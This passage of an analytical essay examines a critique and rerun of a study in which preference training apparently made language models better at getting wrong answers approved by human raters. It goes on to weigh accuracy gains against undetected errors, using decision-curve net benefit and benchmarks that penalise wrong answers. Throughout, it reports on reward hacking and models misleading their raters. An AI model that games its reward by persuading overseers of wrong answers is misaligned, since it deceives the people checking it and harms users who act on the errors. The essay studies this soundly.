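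Chandna and colleagues repaired and reran the general question-answering setting. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, which can take in much longer texts, and gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, where the original had stayed near 50%. (Their appendix gives 36% to 70% for the training run. Since 36% is below chance for two options, early replies that ran out of space before giving an answer probably counted as wrong.)

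To find out how much the stories mattered, Chandna and colleagues also ran a version that went back to the shortened stories but kept their other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full story was necessary for the large gain. But accuracy didn't decline, whereas in their repeat of the original training it fell somewhat while the reward rose. They attribute that original pattern entirely to the missing text. Their test doesn't support "entirely", because the pattern didn't return when they took the text out again. The new model or the new instructions must have played some part.

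They also define reward hacking as a rise in the training reward together with a fall in accuracy. Undetected errors can increase without a fall in accuracy, as they did in the running example, so the absence of this pattern doesn't rule out such an increase. Only human verdicts could show whether undetected errors increased, and the rerun had no human raters.

Suppose, though, that the repaired training had raised the false-positive rate as much as the original training did, from 46.7% to 70.2%. With accuracy rising from 49% to 72%, undetected errors would still have fallen from 23.8% to 19.7% of all answers. They would have increased only if the false-positive rate had passed 85%. Fixing the training could therefore reverse the original finding about undetected errors even if it did nothing to stop the model from becoming more persuasive.

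### The reply

The December 2025 version of the critique by Chandna and colleagues includes a reply from the original researchers that is missing from the ICLR version. They describe the study as a "model organism", an experiment that creates a problem under controlled conditions to examine it. They say the flaws in the reward were part of the design but the effect on people was unintended, because they never instructed the model to deceive raters, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception.

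They defend withholding the story from the task-specific reward model by saying that this imitates real raters, who can't check a long article in a few minutes. They add that popular training software commonly cuts texts short, and that companies without the resources of the largest laboratories may still do it.

The comparison with hurried raters is only partly convincing, because a person with 3 minutes can still look up a quotation, which a reward model without the passage can't do. The earlier research the reply cites also gave its judges other help, such as a debate between two sides and a tool that marked genuine quotations. As for the model-organism description, the paper presents the experiment as a "standard RLHF pipeline" and contrasts it with studies that use rewards designed to be exploited.

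Chandna and colleagues complain that the paper never mentions the missing information. An appendix table does omit the story from the reward model's inputs. But it also omits the story from the language model's inputs, even though the code gave that model part of it, so a reader couldn't have told from the table what each model received.

### Which conclusions survive

The faults are in the training, while the split is calculated from gold labels and human verdicts on the trained models' answers. A bug in the training code can explain why the models behaved this way, but it doesn't change the counts. Raters approved more of these models' wrong answers, and the estimated increase in undetected errors is large enough to account for most or all of the approval gain.

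The cause is much less certain, especially in question answering, where neither the model nor the reward model had the information needed to tell a right answer from a wrong one. The flat accuracy is the result least likely to hold elsewhere, since it disappeared in the only setting that Chandna and colleagues repaired. The programming result is more reliable evidence about weak checks, because the reward there was weak by design and its effect on raters follows naturally from that. It is less informative about learned human preferences, which played no part in that reward.

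There is little evidence from other models, and the study of Tülu 3.1 by Zhu and colleagues relied mainly on automated judges. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many studies that describe AI misbehaviour in human terms need stronger evidence before anyone bases critical safety decisions on them. Fluri, one of the three critics, co-wrote that paper.

The programming result would be the easiest to retest, since the trained model can be downloaded as jiaxin-wen's *MisleadLM-code*. New raters could judge its programs with more time or better testing tools. For question answering, the most useful experiment would be to show raters answers from both the repaired run and its initial model, and count all four cells for each.

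## Weighing accuracy gains against undetected errors

In the running example, training adds 146 approved correct answers and 10 undetected errors. That is a good trade if an undetected error does less than 14.6 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, but the counts don't measure the actual ratio of harm to good.

### Scoring the four kinds of answer

Let an approved correct answer be worth 1, and measure the other outcomes in the same unit:

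| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct, approved | 1 |
| Wrong, approved | −k |
| Correct, rejected | −r |
| Wrong, rejected | 0 |

A model's value is the sum of the values of all its answers. With r = 0, the initial model is worth 400 − 200k and the trained model 546 − 210k. The difference is 146 − 10k, so the trained model is better as long as k is below the break-even point of 146/10, or 14.6. If the trained model's false-positive rate were 80%, it would have 280 undetected errors, 80 more than the initial model, and the break-even point would be 146/80, or about 1.8.

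Rejecting a correct answer already loses the 1 point it would have earned, so r should cover only further harm, such as a user acting on a wrong answer after rejecting the right one. A large r can also make the more accurate model look worse. If raters rejected everything, the initial model would score −500r and the trained model −650r.

In the running example, r has little effect on the limit because raters reject only 4 more correct answers after training. The limit is 14.6 − 0.4r, which is 14.2 at r = 1. If raters had instead rejected 200 of the trained model's correct answers and approved 450, the limit would be 5 − 10r. At r = 0.5 it would be 0, and the trained model would have no advantage at any k.

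### Value at different costs

Calculating the value at several costs avoids having to settle on one. With r = 0:

| k | Initial model | Trained model | Trained model if f were 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 546 | 546 |
| 1 | 200 | 336 | 266 |
| 2 | 0 | 126 | −14 |
| 3 | −200 | −84 | −294 |
| 5 | −600 | −504 | −854 |
| 10 | −1,600 | −1,554 | −2,254 |
| 20 | −3,600 | −3,654 | −5,054 |

Using no answers scores 0. The initial model scores below 0 when k exceeds 2, and the trained model does when k exceeds 2.6. At k = 10, the trained model still scores higher than the initial one, but both do more harm than good. The figure of 14.6 therefore matters only to someone who has to use one of the two models.

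When errors do little harm, it is better to use all of the trained model's answers than only the approved ones. Using them all has a net value of 650 − 350k, which is the higher of the two when k is below 0.74. The raters' verdicts are therefore useful for k between 0.74 and 2.6. If the false-positive rate were 80%, that range would shrink to between about 1.5 and about 1.95.

### Net benefit in medicine

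Doctors face a similar problem when they choose a diagnostic test. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed to read the relative harms from the risk of disease at which a patient would just opt for treatment. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, give the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. The odds at 20% are 1 to 4, so he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. If p is this threshold and n the number of patients, then

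net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × p / (1 − p)

A decision curve plots each test's net benefit against p, along with the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one. If approved correct answers are the true positives and approved wrong answers are the false positives, net benefit is the value above with r = 0, divided by the number of answers. The cost ratio k is the odds p / (1 − p), so someone who would act on an answer only if it were at least 80% likely to be correct has a k of 4.

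The usual weights differ, however. For prostate biopsies, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues suggest thresholds of 10–40%, or a k of 0.11 to 0.67, because missing a cancer is worse than an unnecessary biopsy. People who rely on a model's answers often need to be more than 50% sure that an answer is correct, which puts k above 1.

The two settings also differ in whether r needs a separate value. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) distinguishes the net benefit for treated patients from that for untreated patients, and missed cases count toward the latter. When two tests cover the same patients, the number of true cases is fixed, so each extra case detected means one fewer missed. A penalty of r for a miss then has the same effect on the comparison as raising the reward for a hit to 1 + r, and a single ratio, k / (1 + r), is enough. Preference training changes the number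 of correct answers, so r must be set separately.

### Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers

Some tests of language models also subtract points for errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025) propose stating the penalty in the question. They would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t), the same odds as in net benefit. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and 90% gives 9. (For 75% the paper prints 2, but the formula gives 3.) Some school and university entrance exams have used similar penalties to discourage guessing.

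The penalty for wrong answers can change which model ranks higher. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), o4-mini answered 20.6% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly. The older o4-mini gave 4.6 percentage points more correct answers but 56 points more wrong ones, so GPT-5-mini scores higher if each wrong answer loses more than about 0.08 of the credit for a correct one.

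The same paper tests a simple safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. On the standard questions, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, but the published scores imply that its errors fell from 44% to 14%. The break-even ratio is about 0.23, so the safeguard is worthwhile if avoiding an error is worth more than 0.23 correct answers.

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) measure factual reliability with an index that subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth of the 36 models tested. They also consider a penalty of 0.5, which would raise the score of a model that answers every question and gets half right from 0 to 25.

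None of these scores depends on whether a person would have caught the error. In the running example, the index would rise from 0 to 30, and it would still be 30 if the false-positive rate were 80%. The trained model would score higher at every penalty, because it gives more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. The 10 or 80 additional undetected errors show up only in the raters' verdicts.

A different penalty doesn't solve this. The penalty would have to be k × f / s to match the value of approved answers, up to a constant factor. For a user with k = 2, that is 1.0 for the initial model and 1.43 for the trained one. Using one penalty for both models in a benchmark means assuming that people check both models' answers equally well.

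### Where the cost ratio comes from

An undetected error may take time to correct later, or it may do harm that nobody can correct. Suppose an approved correct program saves an hour. Testers later find 90% of the approved wrong programs and spend an hour fixing each, while the other 10% reach customers and waste ten hours each. The average loss per approved wrong program is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 hours, so k is 1.9.

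Training can change k as well as the number of errors, because a mistake subtle enough to fool a rater may also fool a tester. If 20% of the trained model's undetected errors reached customers, its k would be 2.8. The trained model would then be worth 546 − 210 × 2.8 = −42, compared with 400 − 200 × 1.9 = 20 for the initial model. If k were 1.9 for both, the trained model would be worth 127 more than the initial model.

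The severity of errors varies widely by topic. Kalai and colleagues (2026) point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. Even for the same lift, overstating the limit is worse than understating it. In their earlier paper, they concede that the ideal penalty would reflect real harms but consider this impractical, because the harms depend on the problem, the application and the users.

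Who is harmed by an undetected error also matters. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research with invented cases that they had believed were real. Those lawyers bore at least part of the harm from the error they approved. But if a building manager approves a wrong capacity limit for an elevator, the passengers are at risk. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore set k too low for errors that mainly hurt other people.

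### A gain overall and a loss on health questions

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 questions in the running example are about health, where an undetected error costs 5, and the other 800 are everyday questions, where it costs 1. With invented counts that add up to the original totals:

| | Approved correct | Undetected errors | k | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday, initial model | 310 | 190 | 1 | 120 |
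| Everyday, trained model | 446 | 180 | 1 | 266 |
| Health, initial model | 90 | 10 | 5 | 40 |
| Health, trained model | 100 | 30 | 5 | −50 |
| All, initial model | 400 | 200 | | 160 |
| All, trained model | 546 | 210 | | 216 |

The total value rises by 56, but on health questions it falls by 90, and the trained model's approved health answers do more harm than good. Training added 10 approved correct health answers and 20 undetected errors, so the break-even ratio for health is only 0.5. The pooled ratio of 14.6 obscures this. The total would still rise with any penalty below 7.8 for an undetected health error.

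Averaging the weights doesn't help either. The initial model's undetected errors have an average weight of 1.2, and with that weight the trained model would appear to gain 134 instead of 56. But the average rises to 1.57 after training, because a larger share of the undetected errors are about health.

If the developer can tell the two kinds of question apart, the best choice is to use the trained model for everyday questions and the initial model for health questions, which gives a total value of 306. If not, someone has to decide whether better everyday answers for some people justify more undetected health errors for others. Adding up the scores involves a moral judgement, because it treats these benefits and errors as interchangeable.

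Real models also differ by topic. In Jackson and colleagues' tests in late 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. The researchers warn that the 600 questions they published, out of 6,000, are too few for reliable results by domain. The same caution applies to the 10 and 30 undetected health errors in the example.

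### Choosing without an agreed cost

Comparing models by approved correct answers alone sets k to 0, so leaving out k doesn't avoid choosing a value. Any value can be criticized as arbitrary. According to *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, the profit from a true positive and the loss from a false one are unknown in most applications. For language models, Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's published guidance ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't specify by how much.

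A range for k is usually enough. In the prostate study, basing biopsies on a statistical model had a higher net benefit than performing them on every man or on none, at every threshold from 10% to 40%. Doctors who disagreed about which of these thresholds was right could still agree to use the model. Likewise, people who put k anywhere between 1 and 2.5 should all prefer the trained model's approved answers both to the initial model's and to no answers. If their estimates ran from 1 to 5, they would have to narrow the range before deciding whether to use the answers at all.

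If approved correct answers rise and undetected errors fall, the trained model is better at every k, provided r is negligible. With a false-positive rate of 50%, the trained model would have 175 undetected errors, 25 fewer than the initial model, and its advantage would be 146 + 25k − 4r. Even with k = 0, r would have to exceed 36.5 to reverse the result. When topics differ in severity, approved correct answers must rise and undetected errors must fall within each topic, because the total number of errors can fall while the most serious ones increase.

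If accuracy was flat in the task-specific setting of Wen and colleagues, training lowered the number of approved correct answers and raised the number of undetected errors, so it was a loss at any k. In their general question-answering setting, the break-even k was about 0.1. Training was therefore worthwhile only if an undetected error did less than about a tenth as much harm as an approved correct answer did good, and few people would weigh errors so lightly.

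Sampling error also makes the 14.6 imprecise, because calculating it means dividing by a small difference between two large counts. If we ignore differences between raters, the 95% interval for the change in undetected errors runs from 17 fewer to 37 more. With 37 more, the limit would be about 4, and with any decrease there would be no limit. Reporting the difference in value at each k, with an interval, avoids dividing by this uncertain difference in counts.

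Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, argue that a choice between reasonable options shouldn't wait for statistical significance. In their example, someone hurrying home should take a bus route that has averaged 30 minutes over one that has averaged 35, even if the difference isn't significant. They accept that confidence intervals can help decide whether more research is needed. That seems the right way to use them here too, especially when a wrong choice would be hard to reverse.

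### When users stop checking

All of these calculations assume that users keep checking answers as carefully as the study's raters did. But a user who has approved many answers in a row without noticing a problem may start to approve them out of habit, which would raise both s and f.

Suppose users of the trained model approve a certain share of its answers without looking and check the rest as the raters did, while users of the initial model still check everything:

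| Share approved without checking | s | f | Approved correct | Undetected errors | Better than initial model if k is below | Better than no answers if k is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84% | 60% | 546 | 210 | 14.6 | 2.6 |
| 25% | 88% | 70% | 572 | 245 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 92% | 80% | 598 | 280 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 650 | 350 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

Skipping a quarter of the checks lowers the limit on k from 14.6 to 3.8 in the comparison with the initial model. The limit changes much less in the comparison with using no answers, because the unchecked answers include correct ones that the raters would have rejected. The scores leave out the time saved by skipping checks. If the time spent checking an answer is worth a tenth as much as a correct answer, checking every answer lowers the trained model's value by 100 points, and its approved answers are worth using only if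 k is below 2.1.

Wen and colleagues' raters spent at least as much time on the trained model's answers as on the initial model's, but this is weak evidence about users' habits. In question answering, the raters earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, and most users have no such incentive to check every answer carefully. A developer can find out how users behave by recording which answers they accept in normal use and having experts label a random sample of both accepted and rejected answers. Those labels give the s and f for the calculation, and repeating this after a few months would show whether users have become less careful.
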